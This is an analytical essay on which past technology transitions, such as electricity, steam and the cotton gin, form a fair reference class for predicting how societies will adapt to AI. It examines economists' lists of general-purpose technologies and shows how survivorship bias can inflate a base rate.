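# Which past technology transitions should count when judging how well societies will adapt to AI?

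## What is the argument from past technologies, and why does it need a reference class?

Farming, the steam engine, electricity and the computer each changed how people worked, where they lived and who held power over them. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies. Most of an economy uses them, they keep improving, and they make many further inventions possible, though economists disagree over the exact criteria and which technologies meet them. A transition is the period in which a society adopts such a technology or has to accept it from outside. When asked how well societies will cope with artificial intelligence (AI), many people point to earlier transitions and say that societies have been through this before and came out richer.

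Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies disrupted the societies that took them up.
2. Those societies adapted.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. So societies will probably adapt to AI.

Logicians call this form of argument a statistical syllogism: most things of a certain kind have some property, this is a thing of that kind, so it probably has the property too. The form is legitimate, and insurers rely on it. Its strength depends on what proportion of the kind has the property, how many cases someone has counted, and whether anything else we know about the new case sets it apart. People who make the argument about AI usually don't state the proportion. "Those societies adapted" could mean all of them, most of them, or the ones that come to mind, which are disproportionately the ones that lasted. "Probably" could mean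 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

### Who makes the argument, and how much they claim

Dongsoo Han, a computer scientist at the South Korean university KAIST, gives the argument nearly without qualification. In *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work*, Han (2026) finds "a consistent pattern" in long-term economic history, in which technology reshapes labour markets but does not eliminate them. His claim is about long-run employment, and he grants that the short run can be brutal. He supports it with only two transitions, from the farm to the factory and from the factory to the information economy. He also holds that AI will differ from both in one large respect, because individuals will create their own jobs, whereas landowners and corporations used to create them. That weakens the inference, since his past cases differ from AI in who creates jobs, which is central to his argument.

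Economists as a group take a less definite position. In May 2026 the Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago's business school, asked its panel of prominent American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Weighted by the panellists' confidence, almost two-thirds of the answers were "uncertain", a quarter expressed some disagreement, and 9 per cent expressed agreement. Duncan Weldon reported the result in the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* and in Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026).

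The panellists' comments to the Clark Center are more informative than the totals. Larry Samuelson of Yale makes the argument from past technologies in saying that he expects AI to destroy many types of job and open up many others, "just as with previous technological innovations". Aaron Edlin of Berkeley and Iván Werning of MIT accept the same history but don't draw that conclusion, because this technology could be different. Erik Hurst of Chicago reads the history differently. He writes that labour-displacing technologies have historically shown up as falling participation (the share of adults working or looking for work), not as rising unemployment. People who have given up looking do not count as unemployed, so an economist who checks only the unemployment rate may see no harm in a transition that pushed many people out of the labour force.

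The Wall Street Journal put a similar question to a panel of 16 economists in June 2026. Eight expected no net change in jobs, two expected gains, and five, including Bharat Chandar, expected losses. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar agrees with the optimists that new demand for human work has more than made up for the tasks automation removed in the past. He still forecast losses, mainly because he thinks AI will make people rich enough that fewer of them need a job. He says the question specified neither a measure nor a period, so he chose the share of prime-age adults in the labour force and a horizon of perhaps fifty years. A panellist thinking of wages over the next five years would have been answering a different question. Chandar would also mostly welcome the decline he predicts, so it is hard to classify as either "adapted" or "failed to adapt".

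The largest of these surveys contains the most explicit appeals to history. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, members of the public and forecasters with a proven record of accuracy to predict the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5 per cent a year, a little above the usual projections. Economists' reasons for staying near the trend included "historical base rates" and the past economic effects of general-purpose technologies. The team's own summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that some of the 69 economists noted that decades passed between the spread of electricity, cars and personal computers and the productivity gains from them. A number pointed out that no developed economy has ever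 sustained double-digit growth.

These claims are about speed and size, and they leave open whether people fare well during a slow, moderate transition. They also depend on how capable AI becomes. The same economists give an average probability of 14 per cent to a scenario in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030. In that scenario, their median forecast is for growth of 3.5 per cent and for labour force participation to fall from 62.6 to 55 per cent by 2050. Their 80 per cent range for growth runs from 1 to 7 per cent, so past experience is little help to them in forecasting the effects of AI that goes beyond it.

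Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known version of the comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They take electricity and the internet as models for AI, expect its economic effects to arrive over decades, and write that as automation increases, "humans will adapt" by moving to tasks that machines do not yet do. Most of their historical evidence concerns delay. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until they rebuilt their factories around electricity. Delay gives a society time, but the society may not use it well, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring some of the same problems as earlier technologies, including inequality. They describe this scenario as the median outcome and attach no probabilities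 to it.

Later, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they called their thesis that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies "a very weak claim". They wrote that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess". Readers who cite them as concluding that societies will cope are overstating their claim.

Comparing AI with past technologies does not reassure everyone. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *We are driving in the fog*, Fortune). The signatories also use a past transition as a benchmark, but they think AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time.

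### The outside view

The argument from past technologies relies on a frequency that people rarely state. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares with a new case to estimate how it will turn out. A base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. For transitions, a case would have to be a technology together with the group it affected and the period, such as the power loom and British textile workers between 1800 and 1850. If a class held twenty such cases and the groups in fifteen of them adapted, the base rate of adaptation would be 75 per cent.

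In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from how outcomes were distributed across similar cases. People rely heavily on the first kind of evidence and neglect the second. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later named the two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman's favourite example was a team he joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members privately estimated that they needed about two more years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had given a similar estimate, how long comparable teams had taken. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and the team's own book took eight.

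Kahneman and Tversky's procedure keeps the inside view but corrects it. The forecaster starts with the average for the class, makes an intuitive estimate for the case, and then moves that estimate towards the average. The less well such estimates have predicted past outcomes, the further the forecaster should move it, and if they have predicted nothing, the forecast should be the average. For AI, the intuitive estimate is whatever someone concludes from studying what the systems can do and how firms will use them. Nobody has a track record of such estimates for general-purpose technologies from which to calculate the correction.

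Such hunches do have a history of false alarms, which is the best reason for wanting an outside view here. Weldon recalls a BBC documentary of 1978 on the microprocessor, whose makers announced that the chip would cost millions of jobs and asked whether Britain could survive. The permanent mass unemployment they feared did not come. (British unemployment did pass three million in the early 1980s, though economists mostly blame recession and tight monetary policy, so somebody checking the forecast in 1984 might have thought it rather good.)

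Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of very large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) sets out its three steps. The forecaster first picks a class of finished projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. She then collects their outcomes and arranges them as a distribution, which shows what share overran their budgets by 10, 40 or 60 per cent. Finally, she places the new project in that distribution and adjusts its estimate.

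Consultants applied the method in 2004 to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners put its basic cost at £255 million, or about £320 million with their usual allowance for surprises. The consultants compared it with a few dozen completed rail schemes, of which half had overrun by more than 40 per cent and a fifth by more than 57 per cent. Adding 40 per cent to the basic cost gives a budget of £357 million, which has an even chance of being enough, while adding 57 per cent gives £400 million, which should be enough four times out of five.

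That calculation was possible because the schemes were finished, each had a budget and a final bill, everyone agreed on what an overrun was, and there were enough schemes to draw a distribution. A forecaster who wants to do the same for AI has to supply each of these herself.

### The reference class problem

She also has to choose the reference class, which the Edinburgh consultants did almost without noticing. If they had compared the tram with road schemes, the uplift from Flyvbjerg's figures would have been 32 per cent, and the budget for the same four-in-five chance would have been £337 million. A tram obviously belongs with railways, but guided buses are harder to place. Flyvbjerg's categories put them with roads if they run on wheels and with railways if they run on tracks.

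Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 45-year-old woman who works on a trawler and has kidney failure will die within a year. In this invented example, the yearly death rate is 2 in 1,000 for women her age, 6 in 1,000 for trawler crews and 150 in 1,000 for patients with her illness. All three rates can be accurate, and she belongs to all three classes. The insurer would use the rate for her illness, because doctors understand how kidney failure kills and why its risk is much greater than the other two. That judgement comes from medical knowledge and can't be worked out from the three rates alone.

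The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He observed that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. His example is harder than the trawler because the classes support opposite conclusions. Suppose nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, nine in ten consumptives benefit from it, and a consumptive Englishman is deciding whether to go.

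Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, called this the problem of the reference class. In *The Theory of Probability* (1949, after a German edition of 1935) he recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for insurers, but it doesn't help Venn's traveller if nobody has counted consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, and it helps little with AI. If the class is general-purpose technologies that take over mental work, perhaps only the computer belongs, with the printing press as a doubtful second. Including all technologies would give thousands of cases, but most of them, like the zip fastener, have little bearing on AI.

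In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem affects not only Reichenbach's theory of probability but also its rivals, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, unless they say too little to give any guidance. His remedy is to take conditional probabilities as basic. On that view, "the probability that societies adapt to AI" is incomplete, while "the probability that a nation's average income recovers within fifty years, given that AI is a general-purpose technology" has the right form. Someone who has to act must still decide which condition to use.

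Both sides of the debate over AI argue from past technologies, but they get different speeds of adoption because they chose different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and suggest that, counted by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, prefers to compare AI with social media, search and the smartphone, which took off within years, and doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity at all.

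Judging adaptation involves more choices than which technologies to include. Researchers have to decide which failures to count alongside the successes, such as societies that collapsed or never got a technology to work for them. They also have to decide whether to look at a nation, an occupation or the human species, and whether to judge the outcome ten years after the start or two hundred. Wages, health and political influence can each serve as the measure, and they need not move together. Researchers must also decide how many cases are independent, since a dozen European countries that electrified in the same decades and bought from the same firms are hardly a dozen separate trials.

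The mechanisation of weaving was a success if we judge it by the average real wage in Britain in 1900, but a failure if we judge it by what a Lancashire handloom weaver earned in 1830 compared with 1805.

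## Which technologies are on the lists, and who drew them up?

Economists have already made lists of technologies that can serve as a starting point for counting past transitions. They made the lists to explain economic growth, so the lists are a better guide to which technologies spread than to how people fared during the transitions.

The concept of a general purpose technology comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, whose paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. Most growth models of the time represented technology as a single number that raised output as it rose. Those models could not explain the 1980s, when computers spread through offices but productivity barely grew. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that a few technologies in each period differ from the rest. The three features that usually define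 these technologies (wide use, continuing improvement and further inventions) also come from them, as the economist Alessandro Nuvolari points out in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* (2019). They attributed wide use to a general function the technology performs. The electric motor, for example, turns things, which is useful to both sawmills and dentists. As motors became smaller and cheaper, they made the vacuum cleaner possible.

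### The list of 24

Richard Lipsey, a Canadian economist, drew up the longest well-known list with two of his former students, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), they looked for technologies that stayed recognisable as a single technology throughout their lives, began with much room for improvement, and came to have many users, many uses and many effects on other technologies. They found 24 over about eleven thousand years.

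| Technology | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC | Process |
| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC | Process |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC | Process |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC | Product |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC | Process |
| Bronze | 2800 BC | Product |
| Iron | 1200 BC | Product |
| Water wheel | Early Middle Ages | Product |
| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century | Product |
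| Printing | 16th century | Process |
| Steam engine | Late 18th century | Product |
| Factory system | Late 18th century | Organisation |
| Railway | Mid 19th century | Product |
| Iron steamship | Mid 19th century | Product |
| Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century | Product |
| Electricity | Late 19th century | Product |
| Motor vehicle | 20th century | Product |
| Aeroplane | 20th century | Product |
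| Mass production | 20th century | Organisation |
| Computer | 20th century | Product |
| Lean production | 20th century | Organisation |
| Internet | 20th century | Product |
| Biotechnology | 20th century | Process |
| Nanotechnology | 21st century | Product |

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's last entry, nanotechnology, was a forecast; they expected it to qualify at some point this century. The other 23 entries, from the domestication of plants to biotechnology, have a history that someone could score. Eight entries cover the first ten thousand years, and fourteen fall within the last 250.

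The medieval and early modern dates seem to mark when a technology began to reshape western Europe rather than when it was invented, since Roman millers used water wheels and printers in China and Korea had movable type well before Gutenberg. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, reproduce sixteen of the entries but put printing in the fifteenth century and electricity in the early twentieth.

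Mokyr (2006), an economic historian, admired the book in his review but could not quite see how Lipsey and his co-authors had chosen their technologies. The list leaves out the screw, which is in nearly every machine, but includes the ship, which does only one thing, because it can carry almost anything. He asked why the wheel should count when the pulley, the lever and the ball bearing don't, and whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Lipsey and his co-authors do separate technologies from general principles, such as thermodynamics, that people use to develop many technologies. That distinction explains why calculus is not on the list, but not why the lever is missing. Mokyr also remarked that they had few qualms about being "Whiggish" (telling the past as progress towards the present) or Eurocentric. They mostly wanted to explain why the West grew rich, so their list is not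 a neutral sample for judging whether new technology turns out well.

### Six characteristics and two definitions

The same three economists, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, later tightened their criteria. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018) lists six characteristics that together identify a general-purpose technology.

1. It develops alongside a cluster of technologies that define and support it. Engineers use computers to design chips, which go into better computers.
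2. It makes further inventions possible, many of which nobody could have built or afforded without it, as electricity did for the computer.
3. Some of what it makes possible changes the economy and often society and politics as well. Their example is social media, which depend on modern information technology.
4. It has no close substitutes. Without it, most of the things that depend on it would not work.
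5. It has a wide array of applications, either because it has many uses or because it has one use that most of the economy needs.
6. It starts out crude, often with a narrow range of uses, and becomes more complex.

Because of this slow start, nobody can say exactly when a technology joins the class. Bekar and colleagues think the electronic computer was clearly outside it in 1950 and clearly inside it by 1990, and that its status in between is debatable.

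Bekar and colleagues then offer two definitions that are identical except for one phrase. In the narrow version, a general-purpose technology "has many uses across most of the economy". In the broad version, it "is widely used across most of the economy", even if it has only one use. They say the printing press, the three-masted ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane qualify only under the broad version. Removing those five from the list of 24 leaves 19, and the iron steamship presumably has to go too, which leaves 18. They prefer the broad version because they want to study how such technologies compete, combine and replace one another, and a strict definition usually leaves only one per era.

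Electricity qualifies either way. It developed alongside power stations and transmission lines. In a steam-powered factory, the machines that needed the most power had to be closest to the central drive shaft. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which helped lead to Ford's assembly line. To consider substitutes, Bekar and colleagues imagine a world without electricity, where semaphore and a fast postal service could replace the telephone but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope.

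Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, think that even electricity fails the requirement of having no close substitutes, since gas and electricity companies competed hard for British households in the 1930s. They drop the requirement and use five criteria of their own: room for improvement, variety of uses, a strong fit with other technologies, further inventions in the industries that adopt the technology, and a boost to the productivity of those industries' other inputs. Both sides have a point, because gas can replace electricity for cooking but not for running a computer. The disagreement affects which technologies qualify, because Bekar and colleagues exclude screws and felt-tipped pens for having close substitutes.

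The three-masted ship is a harder case, and some readers had told Bekar and colleagues that it did not belong. Its supporting cluster included rigging, hull design, navigation and marine insurance. It made a great deal of trade affordable for the first time, and merchants who had to raise large sums for risky voyages developed the joint-stock company. The ship even contributed to electricity, because navigators crossing the Atlantic found that their compasses no longer pointed reliably to true north, and the problem led to William Gilbert's *De Magnete* (1600), which made magnetism a science. Nothing could replace the ship on the oceans until the iron steamship. Bekar and colleagues cite the European colonisation of the Americas, Australia and parts of Africa and Asia, which included the conquest of whole peoples, as evidence that the ship changed society.

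They judge that lasers also qualify, although lasers were not among the 24. Astronomers, surgeons and shop cashiers use them, and many later inventions depend on them. But lasers caused no upheaval. Bekar and colleagues say this is because lasers fitted into the existing economy, whereas most other general-purpose technologies forced people to reorganise it.

### Short lists, and definitions that include effects

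Many economists recognise far fewer cases. Uwe Cantner and Simone Vannuccini, quoted by Bekar and colleagues, wrote in 2012 that scholars were divided between those who accept two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution and those who accept a much wider range. The usual short list is steam, electricity and information technology. Paul David and Gavin Wright wrote in 1999 that the longer lists made them worry the concept was "getting out of hand", since history might not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Other lists reflect their authors' interests. Vernon Ruttan studied what American technology owed to the military in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) and arrived at six, including nuclear energy and the space industries, neither of which is among the 24.

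Steam is a doubtful member of even the short list, though it is the first or second example most people think of when they say that societies have been through this before. Nuvolari thinks it was hardly one technology, because engineers who built high-pressure engines after 1800 worked from different knowledge than those who had followed James Watt, and the two traditions together span more than a century. Nicholas Crafts and Terence Mills found that coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture still accounted for two-thirds of steam power in 1870, according to DeSantis's doctoral dissertation, *Is AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2024). Mokyr notes that Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar themselves considered steam a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution.

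Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau shortened the list the most. In a 2005 handbook chapter, they described a general-purpose technology as a new method of producing and inventing "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". They compared two, electricity (1894 to 1930) and information technology (from 1971).

Selecting technologies by their "impact" can distort the base rate. Suppose, to invent an example, that twelve technologies have the right technical features, and that average income was clearly higher fifty years after nine of them arrived. The base rate of success is 75 per cent. If someone compiling a list admits only technologies that brought a large and lasting rise in output, the other three drop out and the rate becomes 100 per cent, purely because of the definition. Jovanovic and Rousseau's wording leaves the direction of the impact open, so a technology that caused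 a long slump would also qualify. But someone who looks for impact in productivity growth figures will mostly find the technologies that succeeded and will easily miss those that didn't.

Bekar and colleagues object on similar grounds. They want to ask which of these technologies disrupt an economy and under what conditions, so they need a list that includes the ones that don't. The evidence they collect is mixed. Railways, iron steamships, lasers and biotechnology show no clear pattern of slowdown followed by surge. Jovanovic and Rousseau find the pattern for electricity, but Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou (2014) find only modest productivity gains from it. If the definition includes effects, whether electricity belongs in the class could depend on whose estimates the compiler believes.

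Carlaw and Lipsey had also built a model economy in which several general-purpose technologies can exist at once, nobody can foresee their value, and some candidates fail. In repeated simulations they found no consistent link between the arrival of a new general-purpose technology and the growth of output or productivity. The effects of technologies at different stages of development usually cancelled out in the totals. When they allowed no new ones to arrive, growth eventually stopped. So a technology could matter a great deal in the long run without visibly affecting the growth figures of its own period.

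Defining the class by technical features creates a different problem for judging adaptation. Lasers would count as a success, although nobody had to adapt to them. A dozen such entries would raise the base rate of success without showing how people cope when a technology does disrupt their lives. The six characteristics also depend partly on effects, whatever their authors intended. To qualify, a technology must have spread through most of the economy and led to inventions that changed society, which excludes any that a society tried and gave up.

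### Testing with patents

Some economists have tried to replace this sort of judgement with a measurement. When inventors apply for a patent, the documents cite earlier patents on which the new invention builds. If later patents from many different fields cite an invention, it has presumably been useful in many fields. Economists turn this into a generality score, usually

G = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

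where each s is the share of an invention's citations that comes from one field. If all ten of its citations come from chemistry, the score is 1 − 1² = 0. If five come from chemistry and five from medicine, it is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Ten citations from ten fields give 0.9.

Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied the method to electricity in 2004. They looked at inventions that American companies patented in the 1920s and at how patents from 1976 to 2002 cited them. The electrical inventions were highly original, but they had lower generality scores than inventions in some other fields, notably chemicals. They were also cited less often and stopped being cited sooner. Moser and Nicholas concluded that their results contradicted the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology.

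Bekar and colleagues' reply is convincing on the particulars. Patents cite earlier inventions for legal reasons, and an inventor who patents a radio has no need to cite electricity. People mention a technology less as it becomes more common. Much of the work of rearranging factories around electric motors was never patented. Moser and Nicholas also had to leave out computers and communications for lack of data. One of their highly general inventions was an electrical contact that stood out because of a discovery about silver–copper alloys, and they counted this as evidence of chemistry's importance.

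They also argue that the statement "electricity is a general-purpose technology" resembles Karl Popper's example "angels exist". Finding an angel would prove it, but failing to find one proves nothing, because one might turn up elsewhere. A researcher can therefore show that a technology belongs on the list, but can show that it doesn't only when its uses are few enough to check one by one, as with felt-tipped pens. If they are right, doubtful candidates are hard to remove and we would expect the lists to grow, which they have. DeSantis mentions published arguments for including cloud computing, blockchain, 3D printing and the internet of things. Studies using patents have found some of the features of a general-purpose technology in recombinant DNA and nanotechnology, so someone who relied on patents alone might include nanotechnology and leave out electricity.

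### Field's objections and the cotton gin

Bekar and colleagues treat the economic historian Alexander Field as spokesman for the historians who doubt the concept of a general-purpose technology. His first objection, in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), was historical. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar had emphasised the practical dynamo of 1867, but engineers had been developing dynamos for decades, and Field thought the steam turbine was the critical innovation for commercial electric power. Historians have likewise criticised Bresnahan and Trajtenberg for naming rotary motion as the general function of the steam engine, since the first engines produced back-and-forth motion. Bekar and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They now describe each general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge with no single founding machine and rarely a definite date, though they class the turbine as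 a separate technology that worked with electricity. This is better history, but a researcher who wants to know how a group was faring fifty years after electricity arrived has to choose the starting year herself.

Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computers have enough in common for anyone to draw general lessons from them. Bekar and colleagues answer that all three share the six characteristics and that economists group unlike things all the time, for example when they theorise about monopolies whose internal workings differ. The comparison is fair, and it shows that a category can be useful for a particular purpose, which for them is modelling growth. But they have not shown that technologies that spread in similar ways also have similar effects on the people whose lives they disrupt, which the base-rate argument requires.

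Another difficulty is that the lists were made in hindsight. Historians suspect that theorists took the defining features from the cases they already had in mind, and misread some of those cases. Bekar and colleagues reply that the technologies with these features form a coherent set, and that some, such as biotechnology, could be recognized early. They also say that computers and the internet came as a surprise, and that hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential but never became efficient enough to spread. Anyone drawing up the list in 1950 would have had trouble predicting that computers would belong on it and fuel cells would not.

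Field's most damaging point for a reference class is that a technology's range of uses doesn't determine its importance. A felt-tipped pen has many uses but little importance, whereas the cotton gin had one use and, he argued, large effects on productivity "and all sorts of other outcomes". Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen, which has many close substitutes, and accept that the gin mattered. They say their theory allows other technologies to have some of the same effects.

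That reply is adequate for a theory of growth, but it leaves a serious gap when judging how societies adapt, as the gin's history shows. Eli Whitney's machine of 1793 removed the seeds from short-staple cotton, which had taken so long by hand that the crop was barely profitable. Planters could then grow cotton at a profit across the interior of the American South, and production rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to around four million in 1860. Over the same period the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million, and slaveholders and traders forced roughly a million people to move from the older slave states to the cotton lands further south and west. The gin was not the only cause. British mills provided demand for the cotton, and the federal government and settlers drove Native nations off much of the land where it grew. But without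 a cheap way to clean the fibre, it is hard to see slavery expanding as it did.

The cotton gin fails every version of the criteria because it did one job for one crop. Choosing technologies by how many industries use them therefore misses harm that a technology did through a single industry. To include the gin, a compiler could add technologies that greatly changed a society, however narrow their use. The compiler would then need to look for similar cases, and gunpowder, which is also missing from the 24, would be an obvious candidate.

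### Has AI passed the tests?

AI was not on the list in 2005, and in 2018 Bekar and colleagues named biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotisation as the emerging members. Most economists who have since considered whether AI belongs on the list have concluded that it does, on evidence of uneven quality. *AI and the Economy* (2026) states that AI satisfies the three usual conditions and supports this by naming fields in which people use it, from medicine to education. Those examples don't establish the claim, though it is quite possibly correct.

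DeSantis tried to measure one criterion, pervasiveness, before AI's economic effects were visible. He tracked AI start-ups, investment, patents, scientific publications and national AI strategies, mostly between 2000 and 2020, and their spread across the world. All of them grew, and he concludes that AI is a general-purpose technology, though he notes that scholars have reached no consensus. His figures measure how much money and effort people committed to AI, which is how he defines pervasiveness. They don't measure how much use anyone got from it, so a speculative bubble could produce very similar curves.

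Baily and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, and they confined it to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They sort inventions into three types by their effect on productivity. The light bulb made work easier, but once every workplace had one, the gains stopped and output per hour went back to growing at its old rate, from a higher level. The dynamo, their example of a general-purpose technology, kept improving and prompting new inventions, so it brought repeated gains. The compound microscope, which they call an invention of a method of invention, made research itself more productive and so could raise the rate of growth for much longer.

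Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They check three things for the dynamo, and the evidence on adoption is the messiest. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau found about 9 per cent of American firms using AI, but the consultancy McKinsey had reported 72 per cent. Baily and colleagues explain that McKinsey surveyed mainly large companies and asked about any business function, while the Census Bureau surveyed firms of every size and asked only about producing goods or services in the past two weeks. Workers were ahead of their employers, with nearly 40 per cent in another survey saying they had used generative AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) gives more recent Census figures, which show the share of firms using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months.

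Baily and colleagues distinguish better models from merely bigger ones, since productivity rises only when the same cost yields more, and they find continuing progress in algorithms, chips and training data. Their evidence that generative AI leads to further inventions is weaker. Much of it consists of new ways to use the models themselves, such as chat windows and coding assistants. One example, a JP Morgan program for reviewing contracts that reportedly saved 360,000 hours of work, dates from 2017, before the current systems existed. Baily and colleagues call their findings an encouraging sign for productivity but allow that generative AI may prove no more important than earlier information technology.

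Better evidence of knock-on invention comes from programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) reports that programmers who use generative AI experiment more with unfamiliar libraries (ready-made packages of code) and combine libraries in ways nobody had before. If that result holds, AI is prompting invention among its users, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third feature requires. However, the study covers only software, where this effect was always likely to appear first.

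*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) accepts that AI is as broadly applicable as steam or electricity but proposes a different name, "General Purpose Cognitive Technology", because its applications are "as broad as human thought itself". Someone compiling a list on that basis would look for precedents in language, writing and perhaps the computer, and would have little reason to include the railway.

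None of these tests uses more than three criteria for membership, and AI might have more trouble meeting the full six. Bekar and colleagues ask whether any other combination of technologies could do the same work. Much of what AI does today is beyond any other machine, but people could do it and often still do. Muscle also did much of the work before steam, so this need not disqualify AI, but it does make it harder to judge whether AI lacks substitutes.

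Passing any of these tests puts AI in a class whose size depends on who drew it up.

| List or method | Criterion | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) | General function, continuing improvement, further inventions by users | "A handful" in every period |
| Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005) | Room to improve, then wide use, many uses and many spillovers | 24, one of them still to come |
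| The same list under the narrow definition of Bekar and colleagues | Many uses across most of the economy | About 18 |
| The broad definition of Bekar and colleagues | Six characteristics, one shared use being enough | No fixed number; adds lasers |
| Baily and colleagues | Wide adoption, knock-on inventions, continuing improvement | 16 examples from the list of 24 |
| Ruttan (2006) | Technologies through which the military shaped American industry | 6 |
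| Cave and colleagues | Five criteria, without the demand for no close substitutes | 5 case studies |
| The usual short list | The clearest examples since the Industrial Revolution | 3 |
| Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) | Protracted impact on the whole economy | 2 compared |
| Moser and Nicholas (2004) | Patent citations from many fields | 1 tested, electricity, which failed |

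## How can a list of successes hide failures?

All of these lists leave out technologies that never spread, such as hydrogen fuel cells. A sceptic might therefore conclude that any base rate drawn from such lists is biased.

Leaving out fuel cells does not distort the base rate of adaptation, because that rate covers only groups that went through a transition. Fuel cells cost investors money, but no society reorganised itself around them, so nobody adapted or failed to adapt. Counting them would help to estimate how often promising inventions become general-purpose technologies, which is a different question. Requiring that a technology spread distorts the rate of adaptation only when a society took up a technology, suffered for it and gave it up, because the count then omits a failed adaptation.

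The choice of society distorts the success rate. An entry such as "three-masted sailing ship, 15th century" gives a technology and a date but no society, so the scorer has to choose one. Scorers usually choose a society famous for the technology, such as Portugal or Spain for the ship, Britain for the steam engine, or the United States for mass production. These countries are famous for it largely because they prospered with it. If the scorer pairs the ship with the Taíno of Hispaniola, whose population collapsed within decades of Columbus's landing, the same entry becomes a failure.

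Lost records also distort the list. Societies that survive a transition keep archives and pay historians. When a group breaks up, its survivors usually join other populations, and much of what they knew about themselves is lost. Many such groups had no writing. Even a researcher who wanted to include everyone affected would find the successes more easily.

A list of successes can hide failures through survivorship bias, the error of estimating only from cases that lasted long enough to be recorded. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) gives the example of David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. David has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had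 reached 100, he would have good evidence for it. The equivalent for technology transitions is to list every group that a technology reached in, say, 1800, and only then find out what became of each.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that 100 groups go through a transition and 60 of them adapt. Historians record 90 per cent of the groups that adapted and 30 per cent of those that didn't. The record then contains 54 successes and 12 failures, and anyone who counts them will find that 54 out of 66 groups adapted, or 82 per cent. In general,

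observed rate = a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f),

where a is the true share that adapted, s the probability that a success enters the record, and f the probability that a failure does.

The calculation is simpler in odds. True odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5 to 1. If successes are three times as likely as failures to be recorded, the observed odds are 4.5 to 1, which is 82 per cent again. The bias depends only on the ratio of s to f. If historians had recorded 9 per cent of successes and 3 per cent of failures, they would on average have found the same 82 per cent, from far fewer cases. A small record makes the estimate less precise but doesn't in itself bias it. More research can even make the bias worse. If historians began by recording 60 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures, the observed success rate would be 75 per cent. Further work only in the archives of successful societies could then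 raise the share of successes recorded to 90 per cent, and the observed rate to 82 per cent.

| True share that adapted | Observed, if successes are 1.5 times as likely to enter the record | 3 times as likely | 9 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 69% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 60% | 69% | 82% | 93% |
| 80% | 86% | 92% | 97% |

If 69 per cent of the observed groups adapted, the rate among all groups could be 60 per cent or 20 per cent.

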